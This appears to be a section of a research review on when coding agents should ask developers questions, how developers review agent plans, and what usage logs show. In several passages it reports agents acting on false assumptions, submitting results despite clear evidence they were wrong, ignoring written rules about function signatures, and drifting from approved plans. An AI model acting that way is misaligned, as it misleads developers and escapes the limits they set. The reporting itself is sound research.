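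A team could measure this by planting a known mistake in a copy of an overnight run, giving some reviewers the agent's usual summary and others a record of which code it changed and why, and timing how long each group takes to find the mistake. These times would also supply the diagnosis time in Zhou and colleagues' checkpoint model, which they measured on shopping carts and image edits.

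## Tests of whether agents ask at the right time

Researchers can test an agent's questions by taking a software task that has an automatic check for success and removing information the agent needs from the instructions. They give that information to a simulated user, a second language model that answers the agent's questions. They then compare how often the agent succeeds with full instructions, with incomplete instructions, and with incomplete instructions plus the chance to ask. The drop in success from the first condition to the second shows how much the information matters, and the third shows how much of that loss the agent recovers by asking.

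*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on shortened versions of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported in Python projects. OpenAI's GPT-4o shortened each issue, mainly by dropping code snippets and error messages. It also played the user, answering questions only from the full issue and otherwise replying that it didn't have the information. When the instructions required agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 89% as many issues as it did when given the full issue at the start. Llama 3.1 70B solved only 54% as many as it did with the full issue.

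Without that requirement, the models almost never asked. In a second test, Vijayvargiya and colleagues gave the agents a random mix of shortened and complete issues and let them decide whether to ask, with three levels of encouragement. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of shortened issues on which the agent asked, followed by the percentage of complete ones. The ideal is 100 / 0.

| Model | Told it may ask | Told to check that nothing is missing | Told that asking is critical |
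|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 / 8 | 58 / 10 | 82 / 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 / 0 | 91 / 24 | 90 / 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 34 / 6 |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69 / 30 | 17 / 8 | 6 / 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 / 46 | 91 / 95 | 94 / 93 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Encouragement to ask questions made Llama ask about everything and made Deepseek ask less. Only the two Sonnet models responded much to the difference between the issues, and each did best with a different prompt. A team that reuses one model's prompt with another could therefore get the opposite of what it wants.

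### Needed and needless questions

Two measures describe an agent's check-ins:

precision = needed check-ins made ÷ all check-ins made

recall = needed check-ins made ÷ all check-ins needed

If the restore ticket leaves out three facts and the agent asks four questions, two of them about those facts, its precision is 50% and its recall is 67%. Low precision wastes the developer's attention, and low recall leads to rework.

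Precision depends on how often tickets are incomplete. About half the issues in the second test were incomplete, and with the strongest prompt Sonnet 4 had a precision of about 96% and Sonnet 3.5 about 71%. If only one ticket in ten were incomplete, the same behaviour would give 75% and 22%. A team that writes careful tickets would therefore find most of Sonnet 3.5's questions unnecessary.

### Gaps that appear during the work

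A shortened issue visibly lacks detail from the start, but many real gaps appear only once work is under way. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around such gaps, half of them software issues from SWE-Bench Pro and half requests for database queries. Annotators put three to five "blockers" into each task, 1,131 in total. About 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions, such as a requirement that gives administrators a special privilege that another source denies them.

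Reviewers removed blockers that an agent could guess, such as a limit of three retries, and kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. The simulated user compares each question with the list of blockers. It gives the exact answer if the question targets one of them and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the blockers when it could explore the database and 11% when it had only the written request. This supports letting an agent read the repository before it asks questions.

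The table gives the first results on the 150 software tasks. A task counts as solved if the agent succeeded at least once in three tries.

| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

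The fall in tasks solved makes the agents' questioning look worse than it was, because a single missed blocker fails the whole task. If an agent has a 35% chance of finding each of four blockers, independently, it finds all four only 1.5% of the time. With a 90% chance for each, it would do so 66% of the time.

Trinh and colleagues combine the two measures in a score called Ask-F1, which is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). An agent that asks 50 questions to uncover four of five blockers has a recall of 80% but scores only 14.5%, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything. But the score gives precision and recall equal weight. In the earlier second-screen example, a question took 4 minutes and a wrong edit wasted 60 minutes, so a developer in that situation should accept quite a few needless questions to avoid one missed gap.

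The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models asked few questions and acted confidently on false assumptions. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a database column that its instructions said did not exist. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about three times as many questions per software task as GPT-5.3-Codex, but most of them did not address the blockers. On some database tasks, it submitted a result despite clear evidence that it was wrong, even though someone was available to ask. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad.

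*ClarEval* (2026) gives a smaller example of asking the wrong questions. The request was to "organize" a list. The GPT-5-based agent asked whether that meant sorting and in which order. Qwen2.5-Coder first asked about side issues and took three exchanges to reach the sorting order. CodeLlama sorted the list in ascending order without asking.

### What newer models do

Newer models do far better on HiL-Bench. In the December 2026 ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33. GPT-6 Astra has 65.32. The figures appear to be percentages of all 300 tasks solved within three tries. The top two models score about twice as high as Claude Opus 4.6, which has 38.33. Opus 4.6 had only 24 in the original paper, so the test or its settings have probably changed.

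A high success rate means that an agent asked most of the needed questions, but it may have asked many needless ones too. HiL-Bench also tells agents that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when stuck. Every task contains blockers, so the test doesn't measure whether an agent refrains from asking when a ticket already has all the information the agent needs.

Recent models still seem reluctant to ask in other settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate ordinary software for simulated users with different habits. On information tasks, where users most often left something out, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Of the 609 questions the models asked, only 24% were about something the user had omitted, and 53% were about something the user had already said. These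 are not coding tasks, but the results are a reason not to treat the HiL-Bench ranking as a general measure of when agents ask.

Gulati and colleagues ran 300 sessions of simulated office work in which agents could ask questions at any time. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In the researchers' experiment on late answers, described earlier, an answer about the goal had lost most of its value by these points in short tool-use tasks, though not in coding tasks.

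### Ways to improve the questions

Since prompts work unpredictably, several groups have separated the decision to ask from the coding. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) used one agent to detect missing information and another to write the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.40% of a set of incomplete SWE-bench issues, compared with 61.20% for a single agent. The pair also asked few questions on simple issues and more on complex ones. *Curiosity by Design* (2025) uses a simpler method. A classifier checks whether a request is clear before coding begins, so it can't catch gaps that appear only when the agent explores the repository.

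Another approach is to check whether an answer would change the program. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that writes programs under alternative answers to a possible question and runs them. If the programs behave differently, the question is worth considering. This is a practical form of the value-of-information rule. On the ClarifyCodeBench benchmark, the method had higher recall and F1 scores than Claude Code and another agent, OpenHands, using the same underlying model. For the restore ticket, the system would have to generate the expiry question and then test the programs on a document more than thirty days old, because they would differ only after that point.

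Model developers can also reward useful questions during training. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B with a reward of 0.3 for each question that addressed a blocker and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, the model also received a reward equal to the fraction of blockers it had found. Both precision and recall improved on new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped on software tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that part of the skill is general.

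The rewards again imply a threshold. Counting only the reward for each question, asking raises the expected reward when the chance of hitting a blocker is above 0.25. On a task with four blockers, each hit also adds 0.25 to the reward at the end, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15. A model trained this way learns to ask even when five questions in six will be useless. That may suit a developer who is waiting at her screen, but probably not one who is running five agents.

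A question can also concern something important that the user can't answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, trained a small model, based on Qwen3 8B, to write questions for a separate coding agent before it started work. The training rewarded four properties:

- The issue did not already contain the answer.
- The question was specific to the issue.
- A typical user could answer it.
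- It concerned the kind of information most closely linked to success, such as error messages.

On 250 incomplete issues, the coding agent solved 22.4% without questions and 41.6% when given the full text. With the small model's questions, it solved 36.8%, closing three quarters of that gap. With GPT-5's questions, it solved 35.6%, only three fewer issues, but GPT-5 asked 5.1 questions per issue and the small model asked 3.0.

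Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, hardly better than not asking. Users can answer a question about which Python version they have, but few know the order in which a program's internal components run. Even for the fully trained model, the full issue contained answers to only about 37% of its questions.

*CLEAT* (2026) trains general-purpose agents to ask valuable questions. It reports that methods with similar rates of asking about vague requests differed substantially in how well they judged whether a request needed clarification.

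### Learning one developer's preferences

All these methods are designed for a typical user. But an agent that knows a particular person's habits can skip some questions. *iPrefBench* (2026), a test for agents on mobile phones, separates facts that only the user can supply from those an agent can infer from the user's history. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) applies a related idea to coding. Its agent uses a developer's past approvals, rejections and corrections to learn when to stop and ask.

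Hedwig first checks hard rules. If the developer writes "never write to files under config/prod/", the harness enforces the rule, so the model cannot override it. Softer advice, such as reusing existing helper functions, goes into the model's prompt when it seems relevant.

If no hard rule applies, a logistic classifier scores the proposed action. It has 13 features, including the size of the edit, how much code it could affect, its type, whether it touches security, the developer's earlier approvals and rejections, and the model's stated confidence. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get z, and converts z to a number between 0 and 1:

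score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

A high score means that the developer will probably approve. In the researchers' demonstration, the score led to one of three outcomes:

- Above 0.90, the action proceeds and appears only in the closing summary.
- Between 0.20 and 0.90, it proceeds, and Hedwig flags it for inspection afterwards.
- Below 0.20, Hedwig stops and asks.

After each decision, the software adjusts the weights in proportion to the error. For an approval, the error is 1 minus the score, and for a rejection, it is 0 minus the score. If the score was 0.9, a rejection moves the weights nine times as far as an approval would.

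The middle band is very wide. If the scores are accurate probabilities, Hedwig will make an edit with only a 25% chance of approval and tell the developer later. In the second-screen example, the agent should have edited without asking only if its confidence was above about 0.93. Hedwig's lower limit of 0.20 makes sense only if a wrong edit wastes little more time than a question, which may be true of a flagged edit that is easy to undo. The scoring doesn't yet take reversibility into account. Other safeguards, such as approval of plans that affect several files, operate separately from the score.

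### The test of Hedwig

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks with 11 write operations in total. They invented a cautious developer, who rejects changes to public interfaces, and a permissive one, who approves nearly everything. Hedwig received 20 invented decisions from each, replayed three times. Claude Code received the same preferences as written rules. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations needed a check-in.

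| Developer | System | Needed check-ins made | Needless check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious | Claude Code with written rules | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Cautious | Claude Code without rules | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive | Hedwig | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive | Claude Code with written rules | None needed | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Hedwig had 100% recall and 67% precision, while Claude Code with rules had 50% recall and 100% precision. The two operations Claude Code let through changed function signatures (the inputs a function accepts), even though the written rules required it to ask about such changes. This is a good reason to enforce important rules in software rather than in a prompt.

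The comparison is too small to show that learning from history works better. It has one run per condition, and the difference for the cautious developer is two operations. The researchers created the invented decisions from the same features that the classifier uses, which made the history unusually easy to learn from. Hedwig also started with 60 training updates, while Claude Code had none, and a different judge might have labelled the operations differently. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative and have not yet run a study with real users.

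The classifier's contribution is also unclear. Hedwig stopped six times for the cautious developer and four times for the permissive one, but the permissive history also switched on a separate preference for fewer check-ins. In a related exercise, the cautious history raised the classifier's weight on risky types of change by 0.24, and the permissive history lowered it by 0.33. According to the paper, a higher weight favours automatic approval, so the cautious developer's rejections made the classifier more likely to approve risky changes, as far as that feature is concerned. Either the paper has the sign reversed or the classifier learned the opposite of what it should have.

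Real approvals would also be hard to interpret. Hedwig infers that people want fewer check-ins when they approve at least 90% of actions. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts overall, so Hedwig would infer this about many of them, including people who approve by reflex. Corrections are probably more informative. If the developer had once told Hedwig that deleted invoices must expire after thirty days, that note could lead it to ask about documents, while the size of the edit and her record of approvals would not.

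### Measuring steering and silence

An agent can ask a good question and then make poor use of the answer. In *Ambig-SWE*, Qwen 3 Coder sometimes learned from the user which files to change, then searched the repository for them anyway. In *Position: Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that success rates hide such behaviour and that researchers should measure steerability, meaning how well an agent gives people points of control and responds when they use them.

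One proposed measure divides an agent's work into stretches that end at control points, such as a choice between two designs. A person intervenes at one of these points, and the agent continues. Researchers then compare what the agent does next with a reference run that reflects what the person wanted, and average the similarity over many interventions. A second measure compares the agent's control points with those in an expert's demonstration.

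The first measure would catch a failure that Ask-F1 misses. If the developer says "delete them after thirty days" and the agent changes the database but leaves the old behaviour in the delete function, the agent asked a good question but handled the answer poorly. But two very different programs can both follow that instruction, and comparing an agent with a single reference run would penalise one of them. It seems more promising to check whether the new behaviour is right and whether the agent left unrelated work alone. Wang and colleagues offer definitions but no results.

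Even if agents write nearly all code, they will still need steering, because some decisions depend on taste or, like the thirty-day limit, on information that only certain people have.

*Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (Bui and Evangelopoulos, 2026) looks at agents that start a conversation without a request, and defines three levels. A reactive agent waits for a prompt, and a scheduled one runs at set times or after set events. A situation-aware agent watches continuously and chooses whether to notify the developer, ask a question, draft a change or stay silent. It then learns from the developer's response.

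In one of Bui and Evangelopoulos's examples, a payment provider announces that it will retire an old interface in two weeks. The agent should say nothing while the developer is dealing with an unrelated incident and no tests are failing. It should tell her once she starts editing the checkout code and warnings appear in the tests. A test of proactivity therefore has to score when the agent stays silent as well as what it says. Bui and Evangelopoulos propose logging the messages an agent considered and withheld, because otherwise nobody can tell whether it chose to stay silent or failed to notice the problem.

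In May 2026, they reviewed public documents on five deployed coding tools and found no evidence that any of them estimates how disruptive an interruption would be or treats silence as a choice. A tool may do either even if the documents don't mention it. They report no measurements of their own, but one measure they propose would suit Hedwig. It compares an agent that learns from feedback with a frozen copy of that agent on the same later decisions, which would show what the learning added.

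### Users who always know the answer

Simulated users answer immediately, never lose their place in other work and usually have the right information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than real people, and Wang and colleagues criticise such simulators as too uniform and agreeable. The tests therefore probably overstate how much agents gain from asking, especially agents that ask many questions.

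Wrong answers from the developer could change the results considerably. In the second-screen example, a question saved her 6 minutes on average when the agent was 50% sure. Suppose some answers are wrong because she misread the question or forgot a detail. A wrong answer loses 20 minutes if she did want the edit and 60 if she didn't, or 40 on average. Asking is better only if fewer than 15% of the answers are wrong.

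Simulated users can make mistakes too. In *PersonaCUABench*, 9% of their answers conflicted with the task, and the average score was 0.14 in those cases and 0.29 in the others. Conflicting answers may have been more common on hard tasks, which could explain some of the difference. Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving the same agent correct, wrong and delayed answers to the same questions.

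Some simplifications make the tests too hard instead. HiL-Bench's simulated user rejects a question that is slightly too broad, when a colleague would probably say, "I'm not sure what you mean, but remember that documents have to expire." People volunteer information, and they can work out from a clumsy question what an agent needs to know. Models whose questions would work well enough in an office may therefore rank too low on these benchmarks.

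HiL-Bench excludes requirements that no reasonable engineer would think to consider, and every gap in its tasks has one definite answer. This makes scoring fair, but it leaves out cases where the developer doesn't know the answer or has forgotten that a rule exists. If an agent asks how long to keep deleted documents, she might reply "forever is fine" and remember a week later that customers were promised otherwise. A benchmark would count the agent's question as a success even though her answer was wrong.

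## Experiments on shared plans and unprompted help

A simulated user only has to answer the agent's questions, while a real developer reading a plan has to notice its problems herself. A misunderstanding is easy to correct at this stage, as in the restore example, because the agent has not yet edited anything.

A plan can also mislead by leaving out a key assumption, looking complete to someone who doesn't know the code, or differing from what the agent later does.

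### How practitioners read plans

Felder, Cena and Chen (2026), in *WAYPOINT*, interviewed 10 software practitioners about the plans their agents wrote. Practitioners often gave small changes straight to the agent. They planned more for large features, unfamiliar systems and sensitive components, but did not always read those plans carefully. Six people skimmed plans, limited their reading time or skipped past them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to inspect the result. One said that reading a skipped section would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

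Careful reading would not have solved every problem. One agent planned to use a dependency that a network restriction blocked, and the restriction was documented only deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said some constraints existed only "in someone's head". The thirty-day promise could easily be one of these. Interviewees often checked whether the agent had understood their request, and a plan for the restore ticket would pass that check.

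Another interviewee barely reviewed finished code because they had already seen it in the plan. A reviewer who works this way may not notice if the agent departs from the plan.

### A plan designed for review

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint, an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor. It replaces the usual plan, a long message in a chat, with a structured document that stays in the repository. The document contains:

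- The scope of the work, what it excludes, and which sources the agent could and could not inspect.
- The agent's assumptions, each with its basis. If nothing in the repository supports an assumption, the agent must link it to a later check or state what happens if it is false.
- The main decisions, with reasons and rejected alternatives.
- Acceptance criteria for each phase, with a command that tests them where possible and a label on those that need human judgement.

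Technical detail for the agent is collapsed. The developer can comment on any passage, edit the text, reject an assumption or add a criterion, then send all her changes back together. Assumptions she doesn't reject count as accepted. This spares her a series of confirmations that she might click through, but it also means she can accept an assumption without reading it.

Sixteen people, mostly working developers and students, planned one feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. The researchers varied the order and which feature was paired with which tool. Both features were for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager that none of the participants knew. One feature, a trash folder from which users could restore deleted bookmarks, closely resembled the restore ticket. Participants worked on each plan until they thought an agent could reliably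 carry it out alone.

After the first plan appeared, review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with ordinary plan mode, including time spent waiting for the agent to revise the plan. Participants sent plans back 21 times in each condition but made more requests with Waypoint.

| What the request concerned | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, acceptance criteria or evidence | 20 | 6 |
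| Corrections or additions to the software's behaviour | 15 | 7 |
| Implementation choices | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| The plan's presentation | 7 | 12 |
| Steering the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Explicit approval of a passage | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

The first three rows contain the requests most likely to change the software or its tests. People made 41 of these with Waypoint and 20 with ordinary plan mode, but they also spent about twice as long with Waypoint, so the rate was about one every seven minutes in both cases. The structured format may have encouraged people to keep looking, but the study can't separate its effect from that of spending longer on a plan.

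The study also doesn't show how many misunderstandings people caught. The tickets were fairly complete and the researchers planted no mistakes, so a "correction" might fix an error or just add something the participant wanted. One participant using Waypoint asked for a 30-day limit on the trash folder, but the ticket had already mentioned automatic cleanup as an option, a hint that the developer in the restore example does not get.

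### From accepted plan to finished code

Agents then implemented all 32 accepted plans without human help, and did the same work in 16 more runs without a plan. All 48 implementations passed every test for their tickets. Since the runs without a plan passed too, these tests could not reveal any benefit from planning. They covered the database and server but not the interface. One implementation from an ordinary plan passed despite leaving out the planned web and mobile changes.

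To look for subtler differences, Felder and colleagues checked whether the agents had kept 51 commitments in the code. Each commitment was a participant's request about behaviour, implementation or testing that was part of an accepted plan and could be checked afterwards. The agents kept 31 of 33 commitments (94%) from Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 (61%) from ordinary plans.

The two percentages are not directly comparable. Participants chose what to ask for, so the two sets differ in size, content and probably difficulty. They came from only 13 people, and commitments in the same plan may succeed or fail together. The agents also had different instructions, since Waypoint's included running each check and attaching evidence.

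Agents broke seven commitments in ordinary plans. Six concerned tests, final verification or delivery in small steps, and one concerned the internal organisation of the code. None was a correction to the software's behaviour. One of the two broken Waypoint commitments did affect behaviour, because the agent built the server side of a restore feature but left out the interface. Waypoint may therefore have made agents more likely to carry out promised checks, but there is no sign that it made them implement the required behaviour more faithfully.

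| Implementation | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| Average cost | $4.15 | $3.29 |
| Average test cases added | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Runs that broke an existing test | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Runs that passed type checking | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |

The extra 86 cents matters much less than the extra ten minutes of review. With the invented times from the restore example, catching a misunderstanding in the plan instead of at review saves the developer about 29 minutes. The longer review would make up for the extra time if it caught about one more misunderstanding in every three tickets. That seems plausible for a feature that touches many files, but not for a small bug fix. The ten minutes doesn't include judging the criteria that Waypoint left for a person to check after the agent finished, which averaged three per plan.

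### Whether agents follow their plans

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a bug-fixing agent, up from 16,991 in the version that Felder and colleagues cite. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a test, fix it, and test the fix. They ran four models with this plan, with no plan, and with six variations of it.

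They scored how closely each run followed its plan:

compliance = (phases covered × phases in order × fidelity)^(1/3)

The first two terms are fractions of the planned phases, and fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that the plan didn't include. An agent that reads the code, makes a fix and submits it without any testing covers two of the four phases. Its score is the cube root of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.63, so a fairly high score doesn't mean that the agent tested its fix.

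All four models fixed more bugs with the standard plan than with no plan. Repeating the plan every five steps raised success further, and a tool could do this without taking the developer's time. Liu and colleagues conclude that a poor plan does more harm than no plan. Part of that effect came from one model, DeepSeek-R1, which wrote malformed tool calls in 349 cases when the plan omitted the reproduction phase. Following the plan also sometimes led an agent to write a faulty test to reproduce the bug and keep changing its fix to satisfy that test, even though it solved the same problem without a plan.

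These plans were general routines for fixing bugs, whereas a developer approves a plan for one ticket. The models were also small or are now old. In the Waypoint study, agents using newer models kept 42 of their 51 commitments.

Agents often depart from plans in other tests too. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) found behavioural drift, such as breaking the plan or switching back and forth between actions, in 78% of unmonitored runs on SWE-bench Verified and 86% on SWE-bench Pro. Correcting agents while they worked improved compliance. Some successful runs included useful work outside the plan, so stopping an agent at every departure would waste the developer's attention. A developer needs to know that the agent dropped the expiry rule, but probably not that it ran the tests in a different order.

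### Approving plans at Atlassian

Atlassian, which makes the task tracker Jira, tried plan approval on its own engineers' work. *Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, HULA. It proposes which files to change and how, and an engineer can edit this plan before approving it. The engineer then reviews the code before opening a pull request.

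| Stage | Issues | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer started with an issue | 663 | |
| HULA produced a plan | 527 | 79% |
| Engineer approved the plan | 433 | 82% |
| HULA produced code | 376 | 87% |
| Engineer opened a pull request | 95 | 25% |
| Team merged it | 56 | 59% |

Only about one approved plan in eight led to a merged pull request, so approval was a poor guide to whether engineers would use the code. Some engineers may have used it without appearing in the last two rows, because they could take it into their own branch. The code may also have been poor even when the plan was sound, but in a separate survey, only 41% of participants agreed that the plans accurately matched the issue description. Engineers may often have approved a plan because they thought it was worth trying, as did the interviewees who could easily reverse a change.

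Short tickets may have been part of the problem. In tests without human help, HULA found 86% of the files that needed changing on SWE-bench Verified but only 30% on Atlassian's own issues. The typical Atlassian issue had about a quarter as much text, and its solution needed nearly six times as much code.

Atlassian's *Introducing HULA* later reported about 900 merged pull requests, but not how many attempts they took. The company's *Reimagining software development around an AI-native SDLC* describes a more recent process in which agents compare each pull request with the original plan before a person reviews it. This check could catch an agent skipping part of the plan, but not a rule missing from the plan.

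### Trust in plausible plans

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge plans. Its 248 participants used an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plans, some could correct each action during execution, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

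The researchers counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a perfect plan or distrusted an imperfect one. In each group, 75% to 97% of people had calibrated trust when the plan was perfect, but only 3% to 27% did when it was imperfect. Being able to edit a plan did not improve calibration on any task.

These figures understate how well people judged the plans. The credit card plan counted as flawed, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time when nobody intervened, so participants who expected that plan to work were mostly right.

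A currency task gives clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Its plan put two transactions into one step, although the tutorial had explained that the agent could perform only one action per step. Without edits, the task failed every time, yet 80% to 89% of the people who could not edit the plan trusted it. To notice the flaw, participants had to think about how the agent would carry out the plan as well as whether the plan's goals were right.

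Editing helped a little on this task, raising success from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged correct plans; in the groups with no control over execution, editing lowered success at setting an alarm from 95% to 75%. Across the six tasks, editing made the plans slightly worse on average and increased mental demand and frustration. The participants were online workers using an old model, and developers may be better at editing plans for code they know. A tool that pressed developers to change every plan could still do harm.

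In a travel task, the plan was correct but the agent often chose an unsuitable itinerary, a mistake that plan review alone could not have prevented. People who could correct the agent's actions succeeded 22% to 23% of the time, compared with 3% to 6% for those who could not.

Some systems therefore let people share the execution with the agent too. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) puts the plan in a document where a scientific researcher and an agent can divide the steps between them. The researcher can inspect intermediate results and change the remaining steps. Microsoft's research prototype *Magentic-UI* (2025) combines joint planning and shared work with guards on the agent's actions. These designs suit someone who stays involved throughout. A developer who starts an overnight run has to make more of the decisions while planning or leave them until morning.

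### Help that nobody asked for

Some assistants offer help while a developer is writing code herself. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students an assistant that read their code and placed suggestions in a side panel. Each suggestion was a one-line summary that the student could expand. The assistant waited until the student had been idle for five seconds and left at least 20 seconds between sets of suggestions. It responded at once if a program failed.

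Each student coded for 20 minutes with one of three versions of this assistant and for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant.

| Version | Gain in test cases passed | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 18.0% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the edit | 12.1% | 80% |
| More frequent suggestions | 11.6% | 47% |

The frequent version reduced the gap between suggestions from 20 seconds to 5 and showed five at a time instead of three. It still improved students' results, but many found it distracting. The researchers also removed some of the guidance in its prompt, so frequency may not fully explain why students preferred it less.

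The comparison with ordinary chat favours the new assistant because the chat assistant could not see the student's code. One student said they preferred the suggestions for this reason. Some of the gain may therefore have come from access to the code, which a chat assistant could also have without interrupting.

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of a coding assistant, all using the same model and basic instructions. Eighteen students each completed three small Python projects, one with each version. The first version responded only to requests. The second could also send messages and edit code unprompted. The third added a visible cursor for the assistant, signs of what it was doing, and conversations attached to particular lines.

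Completion time averaged 16 minutes 46 seconds and did not differ significantly between versions. But students spent about 19 seconds interpreting each response from the unprompted assistants, compared with 34.5 seconds for the version that waited for requests. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the disruption from that version 1.56 on average, compared with 4.61 for the second version and 3.78 for the third. The difference between the second and third versions was not statistically significant, although Pu and colleagues present the third as less disruptive.

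The two unprompted versions offered help 398 times. Students engaged with 53% of the offers, ignored 35% and were disrupted by 12%, which is about 4.4 engagements for each disruption. If every engagement was useful and ignored offers do no harm, the help is worthwhile as long as the average disruption does less than about 4.4 times as much harm as the average engagement does good.

Students engaged most with offers of help that came after they pasted several lines, wrote a comment or ran the program, with engagement rates between 67% and 73%. Comments also caused false alarms, because some students wrote them as notes to themselves. Disruptions per interaction were about three times as common when students were writing planned code as when they were debugging.

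A pause in typing was a poor sign that students needed help in this study, because those who had stopped were often thinking. Yet Chen and colleagues' assistant relied on much shorter pauses, and most students liked the two versions that offered help less often. The form of the help may explain the difference. A student can leave a folded suggestion in a side panel until she wants it, much like McFarlane's negotiated interruptions, but an assistant that edits the file she is working on interrupts her immediately. A coding agent that notices a possible problem while the developer is writing should probably leave a note in a side panel rather than edit the file.

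### Benefits people felt and benefits researchers measured

Participants in the Waypoint study rated their control over the plan at 4.13 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for ordinary plan mode. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan unchanged (3.88 compared with 3.38). Fifteen of the 16 said Waypoint gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But neither their scores on a comprehension quiz nor their ratings of their own understanding immediately after each task differed significantly between the two conditions.

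The quiz had three questions, two of them about the repository, so it could have missed a modest improvement in understanding. Waypoint made people more willing to hand over control without a measured gain in understanding, which may be reasonable if its assumptions and checks gave them better grounds for approval. But the currency task suggests that people can find a flawed plan convincing, and it would be dangerous if Waypoint's tidy format made such a plan more so.

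The evidence on unprompted help has a similar gap between what people felt and what researchers measured. Some of Pu and colleagues' students felt more efficient with it, although they finished no faster. Others felt they understood or owned the code less, but the researchers did not test this. Chen and colleagues measured better results even with the version that most students did not prefer. A team that chose an assistant by satisfaction alone would miss that gain, though developers might soon turn off an assistant chosen only for its test results.

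The measured benefits of plans are more requests about behaviour and testing, and more tests in the finished code. Nobody has yet measured whether structured plans help developers catch more misunderstandings for the time they spend. The checkpoint experiment with 48 people planted errors, though not in code, and measured a saving in time. A similar test could omit an expiry rule from half the plans and allow the same review time for both formats. If developers approved the faulty plans as readily as the sound ones, their greater confidence would be a reason to worry.

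## Usage records of pauses, interventions and approvals

Most participants in those experiments spent an hour or two with an unfamiliar tool. Companies that sell coding agents can record what developers do over months of their own work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 to find out how long people let agents run, who stops the work and why.

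The study draws on Claude Code sessions and on about a million tool calls sampled from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build Claude into their own agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code and time each turn, but it could examine each API call only in isolation. Privacy limits kept staff from reading the conversations, so Claude itself judged how complex each task was and why work stopped.

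### How long agents run

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months, but the longest turns grew. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that the fall may have occurred because many new users joined, changing the mix of users, and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

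The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models were released. Anthropic therefore argues that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it along with better models, but the data can't separate these causes.

A typical session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), so a developer with typical habits would see a turn this long about once every 250 sessions. Most turns end before she could start on anything else, so an average over all turns is weak evidence about overnight runs.

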